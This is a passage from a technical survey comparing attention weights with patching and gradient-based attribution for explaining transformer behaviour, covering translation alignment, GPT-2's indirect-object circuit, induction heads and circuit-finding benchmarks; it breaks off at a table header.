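3. Train a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs, inserting each map into the attention of its encoder.
4. Give the student new source sentences with their maps, and compare its translations with the human ones.

They added the maps to the student's attention scores, multiplied or averaged the two, or replaced the scores with the maps. The teachers were Marian, a small model for a single language pair, and mBART, a multilingual model about eight times as large. The table shows how much the maps changed the student's German-to-English BLEU score, which was about 26 without them.

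| Method | Marian, multiplied | Marian, added | mBART, multiplied | mBART, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers and heads averaged | +20.0 | +14.7 | +12.9 | −1.1 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +16.0 | +25.3 | +17.3 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | +11.8 | +9.6 | +6.2 | +3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +7.8 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient times input | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.1 | −1.2 |
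| Gradient SHAP | +3.3 | +1.7 | −1.2 | −2.8 |

Attention did as well as value zeroing and much better than the gradient methods with Marian, but with mBART it fell far behind value zeroing and was slightly harmful when added. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that mBART's attention was highest on the last source token for nearly every word of the translation, the same problem that Ferrando and Costa-jussà described. Value zeroing largely avoids this problem because zeroing a vector changes little if the vector was already almost zero. Masking the last token before inserting the attention maps might have closed part of the gap.

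The gradient methods were also at a disadvantage. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the length of each token's score vector, which removes the sign. They added noise only in Gradient SHAP, although smoothing with noise had greatly improved the gradient scores in Ding and colleagues' transformer.

### What the maps give away

More seriously, the maps depend on the translation the student has to produce. For example, if the source is "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" and the human translation is "I have read the book", a good map links the third English word to "gelesen". Before producing any words, a student given this map can use the verb's position to favour "I have read" over "I read". Gains of 20 points are far larger than one would expect from an explanation of the source sentence alone.

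Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it an oracle setting and using the scores only to compare methods. As a check, they gave the student random maps, which lowered its German-English score by 2.8 points, and nearly diagonal ones, which lowered it by 4.2. So the content of the maps matters, but this does not rule out a leak, because neither kind of map contains information about the translation's wording. A better control would be a map from an alignment program that has never seen the teacher. If it helped the student as much as attention did, the gain would come from knowing the translation's structure and would not be evidence of how the teacher works.

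They also ran a version closer to a test of faithfulness, in which the student had to reproduce Marian's own translations. Attention raised the German-English score from 54.6 to 75.4, value zeroing to 74.2 and integrated gradients to 67.3. The leak remains, however, because the researchers computed the maps on those same translations.

The results also depended on where the maps went. One axis of a map stands for source tokens and the other for tokens of the translation, so its natural place is the student's cross-attention. There, most maps made the student worse:

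| German to English, cross-attention | Multiplied | Added | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.2 | −8.9 | −10.1 |
| Value zeroing | −1.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | +2.6 | −1.0 | −2.9 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map stops matching the student's output. Once the student's translation differs from the human one, the scores for the fifth word, for example, may belong to a different word. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the encoder benefits, since it can use the whole map before the student produces any output. But a leak helps most when the whole map is available from the start. The ranking of the methods also changed, with integrated gradients doing best of the three in cross-attention, where they brought the largest gain for French, 4.7 points. If the test measured how well each map describes the teacher, the ranking should not depend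 on where in the student the map is used.

Another of their experiments suggests that the test measures how easily a transformer can learn the maps. They trained a separate transformer to predict the maps from the sentence pairs, and checked how often it found the three highest-scoring source tokens. The better it could predict a method's maps, the more those maps helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. Attention maps are unsurprisingly easy for a transformer to learn, since they come from one. A faithful map of an irregular dependence would be harder to learn and would do badly on the test. The results therefore show that Marian's averaged attention contains a lot of usable alignment information, but they are weak evidence that it is more faithful than gradients.

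### Translation without cross-attention

Most current language models have only a decoder, so they have no cross-attention. The instructions, source sentence and translation so far form a single text, and the same heads attend to all of it. Extracting an alignment therefore requires knowing where the source sentence is in the prompt and which heads to look at.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses attention to decide which drafted words to keep in simultaneous speech translation, which begins before the speaker has finished. The system marks the source text in the prompt and has Gemma 4, a Google language model, draft the next few words of the translation. For each drafted word, the system finds the source word with the most attention. If the speaker has not yet reached that source word, the system discards the drafted word and everything after it.

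Fuxa and Macháček used a version of Gemma 4 with 336 heads. They scored each head by how often its highest weight on the source fell on the correct word, and kept the best eight for each language pair. For English to German, these eight heads together found the right word for 90.4 percent of the aligned tokens, compared with 68.5 percent for all 336. The word alignments used to choose the heads came from another language model, GPT-5-mini. The choice of aligner may not matter much, because in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which uses language models as aligners to find heads that work across languages, two different aligners agreed on at least 48 of the top 50 heads.

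The better alignments hardly affected the translations. With all 336 heads, the system scored 0.885 on an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.879 for the best eight, and the delay grew by only 0.1 seconds. The system needs only a rough estimate of how far into the source a drafted word reaches to decide whether to wait. An alignment can be accurate enough for that decision without being a good explanation of why the model chose the word.

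The selected heads also put most of their weight outside the source. In 78 test prompts, 81 percent of the attention from drafted words went to other parts of the prompt, including the instructions and the translation so far, and 17 percent went to the source. The attention outside the source is harder to interpret than attention to an end-of-sentence token with an empty vector. Some of it may go to tokens that contribute little, and some may reflect real use of the earlier translation, as with "ladies" and "gentlemen", but the weights don't show which.

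Patching gives some idea of which heads matter for the output. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts with example translations, then corrupted the examples by mixing the target languages or by pairing sentences with unrelated ones. They restored one head at a time and found that fewer than 1 percent of the heads clearly helped recover the correct next token. The heads that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the sentence's meaning. They also report that Binbin Liu and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that align tokens and confirmed that these heads matter for translation. Such ablation shows that a head is needed, but its attention weights may still be a poor guide to what it contributes to a particular word.

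### How current programs align words

People who only want good word alignments now mostly use other methods. In *TransAlign*, Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025) use a translation model but skip its cross-attention, which they say aligns words poorly. They run the two sentences through the encoder separately, compare every token vector in one with every one in the other, and link pairs that match well in both directions. Without training on alignments, this gave an error rate of 17.7 for English and German, or 11.8 when they left out common words with little meaning.

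*OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares token vectors in a similar way, but uses an encoder trained for the task, partly on human links. It reports an error rate of 11.0 for German and English, compared with 20.6 for GIZA++. BinaryAlign, which needs a separate model trained on human links for each language pair, reached 7.8 on the same sentences. These programs compare two finished sentences and would give the same links whether a person or a model had written the translation, so their low error rates don't show how a translation model chose its words.

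## Attention patterns and patching effects in studied circuits

Once patching has identified the heads behind a behaviour, researchers can compare where each head attends with how changing that head affects the output.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's attention pattern, its table of weights, comes from two matrices, W_Q and W_K. Since other matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head writes, two heads can have identical patterns and opposite effects. Suppose that two heads each give "Mary" a weight of 0.6, and that their transformed value vectors for "Mary" have the same length but point in opposite directions. At full weight, one would raise the logit for "Mary" by 5 and the other would lower it by 5:

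```
head 1:  0.6 · 5    = +3
head 2:  0.6 · (−5) = −3
```

Raw attention and norm-weighted attention each give these two heads the same score, but patching can distinguish them. Patching can also identify a third head that has the same attention pattern but whose output no later layer uses.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, continues sentences like this one:

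```
When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
```

The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

The researchers first looked for heads that affect the output directly. Ordinary activation patching also picks up effects that pass through later heads, so they developed a variant called path patching:

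1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol. Save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the head under study its output from the version with unrelated names, and hold all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Save the vector that now reaches the receiver, the part of the model whose input is of interest. For direct effects on the output, this is the final state of the residual stream.
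4. Run the original sentence once more with the saved vector in place, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through them, while routes through the MLPs stay open.

Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from 0) caused a large drop in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these name mover heads. From the last position, they gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. The more weight they put on a name, the more their output favoured that name, with correlations above 0.81 over 500 sentences.

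To test what these heads write regardless of where they attend, the researchers passed the vectors of various names directly through each head's value and output matrices and converted the results to logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. These three heads copy whatever name they attend to, so their attention weights are a good guide to their effect.

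Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but patching them raised the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of what these heads write, the heads scored 98 percent on the same copying test, compared with 12 percent for an average head. These heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so reading a heat map of their attention as support for "Mary" would get the direction of their effect wrong. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is mistaken.

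### Attention to one word, information about another

The name movers could attend to "John" instead of "Mary", so something must direct them. Wang and colleagues used path patching again, with the name movers' queries (the vectors that determine what a head attends to) as the receiver. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. From the last position, these heads gave the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51.

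A heat map of these four heads suggests that the model is using the word "John". To see what the heads pass on, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name was repeated, and others changed where it first appeared. The table shows the resulting logit difference.

| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Swapped position |
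|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping only the position made the wrong name more likely than the right one, while changing only the name left the right one ahead by a smaller margin. The heads attend to the second "John", but the more important information they read there is the position of the first "John", which earlier heads have written into the vector at the second.

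### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues next removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of them had attention patterns much like those of the name movers even in the intact model, two attended equally to both names, and the other two attended mainly to "John". The negative heads changed as well, and 10.7 now pushed the output slightly towards the right name. The cause is unclear, though Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

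Both attention patterns and removal can therefore mislead about a head's importance. In the intact model, four of the backup heads attend much as name movers do but contribute little to the answer. Removing the name movers would suggest that they hardly matter either, although they make most of the contribution to the answer when they are present.

The full circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. But removing some sets of heads hurt the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The researchers left the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The study therefore gives good evidence that the listed heads have the effects described, but weaker evidence that the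 remaining heads have none.

### How the choice of patch changes the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how many of these heads they could find with ordinary activation patching. They corrupted the second "John" by either replacing it with "Mary" or adding random noise to its embedding. They then restored one head at a time to its clean output, and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results for four of the circuit's groups of heads.

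| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | Heads that steer them (of 4) | Negative heads (of 2) | Induction heads (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

None of these combinations found more than one name mover, although the name movers are the heads that write the answer. The main reason seems to be the choice of word to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every technique found all three name movers. They suggest that each corruption traces different information, and that changing the first two names shows where the model handles the names themselves. Someone who corrupted only the second "John" might have concluded that two heads that attend strongly to "Mary" were irrelevant.

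Noise also changes the attention patterns. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. With a swapped name, they attended just as selectively to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, with weights of 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the four steering heads fully restored the logit difference after a swap, to 1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean value, but only brought it to 0.49 after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it normally helps the model detect the repeated name. Attention weights from a clean run and patching effects measured under noise therefore reflect two different states of the model.

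The metric can hide a head too. With a swapped name and probability as the metric, the search missed negative head 11.10. The corrupted model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for counting as found was almost as low:

```
mean − 2 standard deviations = 0.003 − 2 · 0.015 = −0.027
effect of head 11.10                             = −0.022
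```

Logits have no such lower limit, and the head's effect showed up in the logit difference. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Otherwise, these heads would look as if they helped to choose between Mary and John.

Patching one component at a time can understate what several do together. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers. The largest effects were 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. However, joint patching shows that a group matters without showing which members do. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise, using the logit difference, trying several words to corrupt, and starting with single layers.

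### Induction heads and what their score leaves out

Researchers often identify induction heads by their attention patterns alone. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the word that followed "cat" the first time, and makes "sat" more likely to come next. It can find "sat" because a head in an earlier layer has recorded at that position that the preceding word was "cat".

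Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, require two properties: the head must attend to the token that followed earlier, and its output must raise that token's logit. The usual induction score covers only the first. The experimenter repeats a sequence of, say, 50 random tokens, and averages the attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

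```
induction score = average over i of A( second copy of token i → first copy of token i+1 )
```

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of its input. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

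Removing an attention head with a high induction score can have little effect on a model. In eight small language models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with induction scores of 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. The paper set the output of each model's top induction head to zero and measured how much worse the model completed repeated sequences. The effect was clearly larger than for random heads in only three of the models, and it was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models. Other induction heads may have compensated, since the experiment removed only one. In the smallest model, removing the MLP in the same layer did more damage than removing the head.

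The pattern can also appear without the function it is named after. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that induction-like attention weakened but did not disappear when training gave the model no reward for copying from its context, and that some of it appeared even in an untrained model. When the researchers inserted a trained model's record of which token came before each position, the highest induction score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, which is still low.

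In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", two induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". In this task, later heads use the induction heads' output as information about the position of the first "John". From the induction heads' score, one would expect them to promote "went" as the next word.

### Choosing heads by their effect instead

A common test of in-context learning gives a model several worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and then a new country. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the heads that carry the task and found that the most influential ones attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Several of these heads did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so the usual induction score would have missed them even though their attention to the answers resembles induction.

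Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two ways of choosing heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed the induction score from attention alone and measured a second, causal score by patching:

1. Average a head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
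3. Insert the average output and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by causal score had none in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. But in most models, the heads with the highest causal scores still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the attention pattern gives some information about which heads matter.

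Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on the worked-example tasks more than removing random heads did. Earlier studies had found this too, including *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), which chose its random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. But removing the heads with the highest causal scores reduced accuracy more, especially in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test, excluding from each group any heads that ranked in the top 2 percent on the other group's score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining causal heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

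The first of these two results partly follows from the test's design, because leaving out the heads with the largest measured effects on such tasks makes the remaining induction heads look less important. The causal score also has an advantage because it comes from the same kind of tasks as the test, although Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for choosing and testing heads. The second result is more informative because it shows that heads without a strong induction pattern can matter a great deal.

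The conclusion also depends on the definition of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing causal heads in most of the larger models, though the gap shrank with model size. Induction heads may therefore matter for predicting ordinary text but contribute little to tasks defined by examples.

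Many heads that ended training with high causal scores had high induction scores earlier in training, but those induction scores then declined. As these heads' effect on the tasks grew, their attention patterns became a worse indicator of that effect.

### Heads that attend to the odd one out

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, found a sharper mismatch in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Some heads, which the researchers call novelty heads, attended mainly to the item that occurs only once. Here that item is B, which is also the answer, so one might expect these heads to be essential.

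In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, removing the 800 that best matched the novelty pattern lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. Removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50 percent. By contrast, removing just the 125 heads with the largest patching effects brought it below 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Across the 17 models, removing an eighth of the heads in order of their causal effect cost about 43 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. (For most of the models, the researchers estimated these effects with attribution patching.)

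Heads that attended to the repeated items did contribute, since removing them lowered performance by up to 11 points more than removing random heads. The experiment removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the task, but it did the same to the random heads. Novelty heads were also unimportant in seven of eight further tests on Llama-3.1-70B, where removing them did less damage than removing random heads, so they do not seem to serve some other common purpose.

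### Prime numbers in an elliptic curve model

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank roughly describes how many rational solutions it has. The model read 128 numbers computed from each curve and was about 99 percent accurate. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others, so a good method should concentrate on the primes.

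In all 50 models that Konda trained, first-layer attention correctly favoured prime positions, on average by a factor of at least two, but the weights were a poor guide to which primes mattered. To measure each position's importance, Konda patched one position at a time between curves of different rank and recorded the share of the logit difference recovered. The table gives some of the results for a representative model, with the attention weights of one first-layer head.

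| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Patching position 31 had the largest effect, even though that position received almost no attention. Position 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Position 13 ranked second on both measures.

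Konda presents this as a case of attention failing to reflect causal importance, which is fair for this head. However, only heads can move information between positions, so the information at position 31 must reach the output through some head. It may travel through a different head, through the second layer, or through a small weight on a long value vector, and the table doesn't show which. The effects are also small and close together, so the exact order of the positions is less reliable than the contrast between 31 and 11.

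### Focused attention with and without an effect

In another 2026 experiment, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues tested whether heads with focused attention matter more. Their paper, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, examined TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads for the between-column attention they studied. They gave it tables in which the target was a · b + c and measured the spread of each head's attention with an entropy score, which is 0 when all the weight is on one place and 1 when the weight is even.

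In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were equally focused, both with a score of 0.22. Removing head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other head in any layer, while removing head 0 had almost no effect. Focus is therefore not enough to make a head important. But Gupta and colleagues did not examine where the heads attended, so the two may have read from different columns, and the experiment doesn't show that heads with the same attention pattern can differ in effect.

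They also report agreement between attention focus and patching. Head 2's attention was most focused in layer 6 (counting from 0), and restoring the head's clean output also had its largest effect there. But removing the head did the most damage in layer 0, so the agreement depends on the intervention. On a second task with 50 input columns, the agreement was weaker. Patching had its largest effect in layer 13, where attention was fairly focused but less so than in layer 6, and patching there moved the prediction in the wrong direction.

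The clearest agreement comes from much smaller models. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 transformers with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters each. The models read groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause and two for its effects, which matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols. After seeing one or both effects, a model had to infer the likely cause.

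In each model, one layer concentrated its attention and the other spread it widely. The concentrated layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14. Mohammadpour and Franke patched the attention output of one layer at a time between sequences that called for different predictions. In both groups of models, patching the concentrated layer recovered a large part of the difference between the predictions, while patching the other layer recovered almost nothing. Patching both layers together recovered no more than patching the concentrated layer alone.

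Here the attention pattern indicated the layer that mattered, but it left out much of the explanation, since patching the residual connection alone recovered 47 percent of the difference. The pattern also depended only on position, whichever symbols appeared, so it could not show which cause the evidence favoured. That information was in the vectors that the head combined.

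## Scoring attribution methods on models with known circuits

Researchers find circuits in pretrained models by patching, so the results share patching's weaknesses. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads hid how much the name movers contribute. One alternative is to choose a circuit, build a transformer that implements it and check which methods recover it. This is the nearest thing to ground truth about a mechanism. The methods mostly score connections from the output of one component, such as a head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. The tests below leave out raw attention but include a method related to norm-weighted attention.

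### Building a transformer around a circuit

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights. The program determines what each head and MLP does, so we know the circuit with certainty. But most of the weights and activations in such a model are zero, which makes it very unlike a trained one.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled circuits. They assigned each part of a compiled model to a component of the new one and trained for three goals:

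1. The new model gives the right answer.
2. If the researchers patch a part of the compiled model and the component assigned to it in the same way, both models give the same output.
3. If they patch a component that has no assigned part, the output stays the same.

An older training method had only the first two goals, and components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. With the third goal, they had little effect.

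InterpBench has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, an automated search that patches connections to see which ones matter, performed best. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients between the two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Plain attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because these models had very small gradients.

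### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses one model with a built-in circuit and four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions.

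For the built-in circuit, the score is the chance that a random connection inside the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pretrained models have no certain circuit, so the benchmark tests how well the top-ranked connections work on their own. It keeps the top 0.1 percent of connections, then 0.2 percent, and so on up to all of them. Each time, it patches the remaining connections with activations from a different prompt and computes:

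```
faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)
```

Here m is the logit difference, and m_empty is its value when every connection is patched. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −2 and the chosen circuit 2.5, faithfulness is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75.

Two metrics summarise faithfulness across all circuit sizes. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness, and higher counts as better. The table gives the distance for the three combinations of model and task on which Mueller and colleagues could run edge activation patching, which patches every connection separately. It also gives the average distance over all 11 combinations.

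| Method | Built-in circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients, from inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| With integrated gradients, from activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
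| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did worse than its approximations outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. Neither reason obviously explains why exact patching scored 0.28 on the built-in circuit, a score that means connections outside the circuit usually ranked above those inside it. Another possible cause is a problem with the signs of the scores.

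The differences among the scores from 0.71 to 0.81 in the same column deserve little weight, because they come from a single model and random scores averaged 0.44 there instead of 0.5. A weakness of the distance is that the small circuits people could study in detail hardly affect it, since circuits with fewer than a tenth of the connections make up only a tenth of the range of sizes.

Integrated gradients also had an advantage on a task outside the benchmark. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. In four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, attribution patching with integrated gradients had a performance ratio of 0.92 to 0.97, against 0.84 to 0.96 for plain attribution patching, and was better in seven of eight comparisons.

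### Routes built from vector contributions

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses the same contribution vectors as norm-weighted attention, but scores each one by ALTI's measure of how close it is to the overall sum, with the residual stream included, rather than by its length. The method starts at the last position in the last layer, keeps each connection whose share exceeds a threshold, and repeats this step from wherever those connections lead.

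Tracing the routes that information takes through the model requires one ordinary run. On 50 sentences of the "Mary and John" kind, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. The routes consisted largely of heads that patching had already found, but they also included several heads that were active in almost every sentence, whether or not a name was repeated.

Those extra heads help explain the method's poor results on the pretrained models. The benchmark replaces the activations on every excluded connection with those from a similar prompt, so a head that does the same thing for both prompts doesn't need to be in the circuit. Ferrando and Voita want to find such heads, but including them doesn't improve the benchmark score. The method also doesn't take the answer into account, so like ALTI it can favour a large contribution that doesn't affect the logit difference.

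However, the benchmark tests scores like norm-weighted attention only indirectly. Mueller and colleagues adapted the method to score connections between whole components, so it treats a head's output as one vector and doesn't separate the contributions of the tokens the head attends to.

### When attention makes up for a missing token

A head can hide the importance of the tokens it attends to. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. It comes from softmax, which converts a head's match scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and values 1, 1 and 0. The first two carry the same information.

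| Tokens masked | Resulting weights | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.98 | |
| First | 0, 0.96, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.96, 0, 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

Masking either token alone shifts its weight to the other, so both look unimportant. The gradient has the same problem. With s for the weights and v for the values, the derivative of the output with respect to token j's match score is:

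```
gradient_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k · (v_j − v_k)

first token:                 0.49 · (0.49 · 0 + 0.02 · 1) = 0.01
if the second value were 0:  0.49 · (0.49 · 1 + 0.02 · 1) = 0.25
```

The first token's gradient is 25 times smaller only because the second token carries the same information. Raw and norm-weighted attention avoid this error, since each gives both tokens 0.49. The gradient of the output with respect to the value vectors is also unaffected. The methods understate the part of the model that made the head attend to these tokens.

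Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most influential 1 percent of attention weights in several language models. They found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest match scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### What GIM corrects and what it gains

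Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes the backward run in three ways:

- It recomputes the attention weights with all match scores halved, which makes them more even. In the example they become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The first token's gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.04, while the gradient of 0.25 in the case without duplication hardly changes.
- It holds the normalisation factor fixed. Otherwise, removing one component makes normalisation amplify the rest, which hides part of the loss.
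- It halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. If an input of 3 becomes 3 · 4 = 12 on one side and 3 · 5 = 15 on the other, the product is 180. Gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the input's effect once through each side.

On the benchmark, a circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a performance ratio of 1, so a higher ratio is not always a closer match. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with integrated gradients (from inputs), 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 0.40 for information flow routes. A ratio above 2 means that the circuits favour the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model does, which can happen when they leave out components that reduce that preference, such as the negative heads in GPT-2 small. GIM seems better at separating helpful components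 from harmful ones.

It was no better than integrated gradients at reproducing the model, with the same average distance of 0.07. Edin and colleagues consider the distance flawed because it can penalise a method for correctly finding and including strong negative components. That may matter in small circuits, but matching the model's behaviour is the more relevant aim when explaining what the model does. Owusu and colleagues avoided the ratio's problem by capping faithfulness at 1.

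Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score input tokens on six datasets, including film reviews and fact checking. The table shows their results averaged over the five Llama and Qwen models for which they had scores from AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
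| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM clearly beats the two older gradient methods and is about level with AttnLRP. Self-repair is common, but GIM's correction for it improves token rankings much less than the method's other two changes do. In a separate check on five models, leaving out that correction lowered average comprehensiveness only from 0.67 to 0.66 and worsened sufficiency from 0.29 to 0.32. Leaving out the fixed normalisation lowered comprehensiveness to 0.55, and leaving out the halving of products lowered it to 0.36. Edin and colleagues did not run this check on circuits.

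### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching is a linear estimate, so it misses any change in slope. Suppose the output is a + 0.5a², where a is an activation, and the patch moves a from 0 to 1. The slope at a = 0 is 1, so the estimated change is 1, but the true change is 1.5.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to how later parts of the network respond to the patch. The curve of the patched component's own activation function was almost useless for predicting the error. They therefore compute how the slope changes through the whole network, which takes one more backward run per component. In the example, this adds the missing 0.5. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, flagging estimates for which this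 ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89 percent of those that were off by more than half, although most of the flagged estimates were not that far off.

The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the patch into smaller moves and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | GIM |
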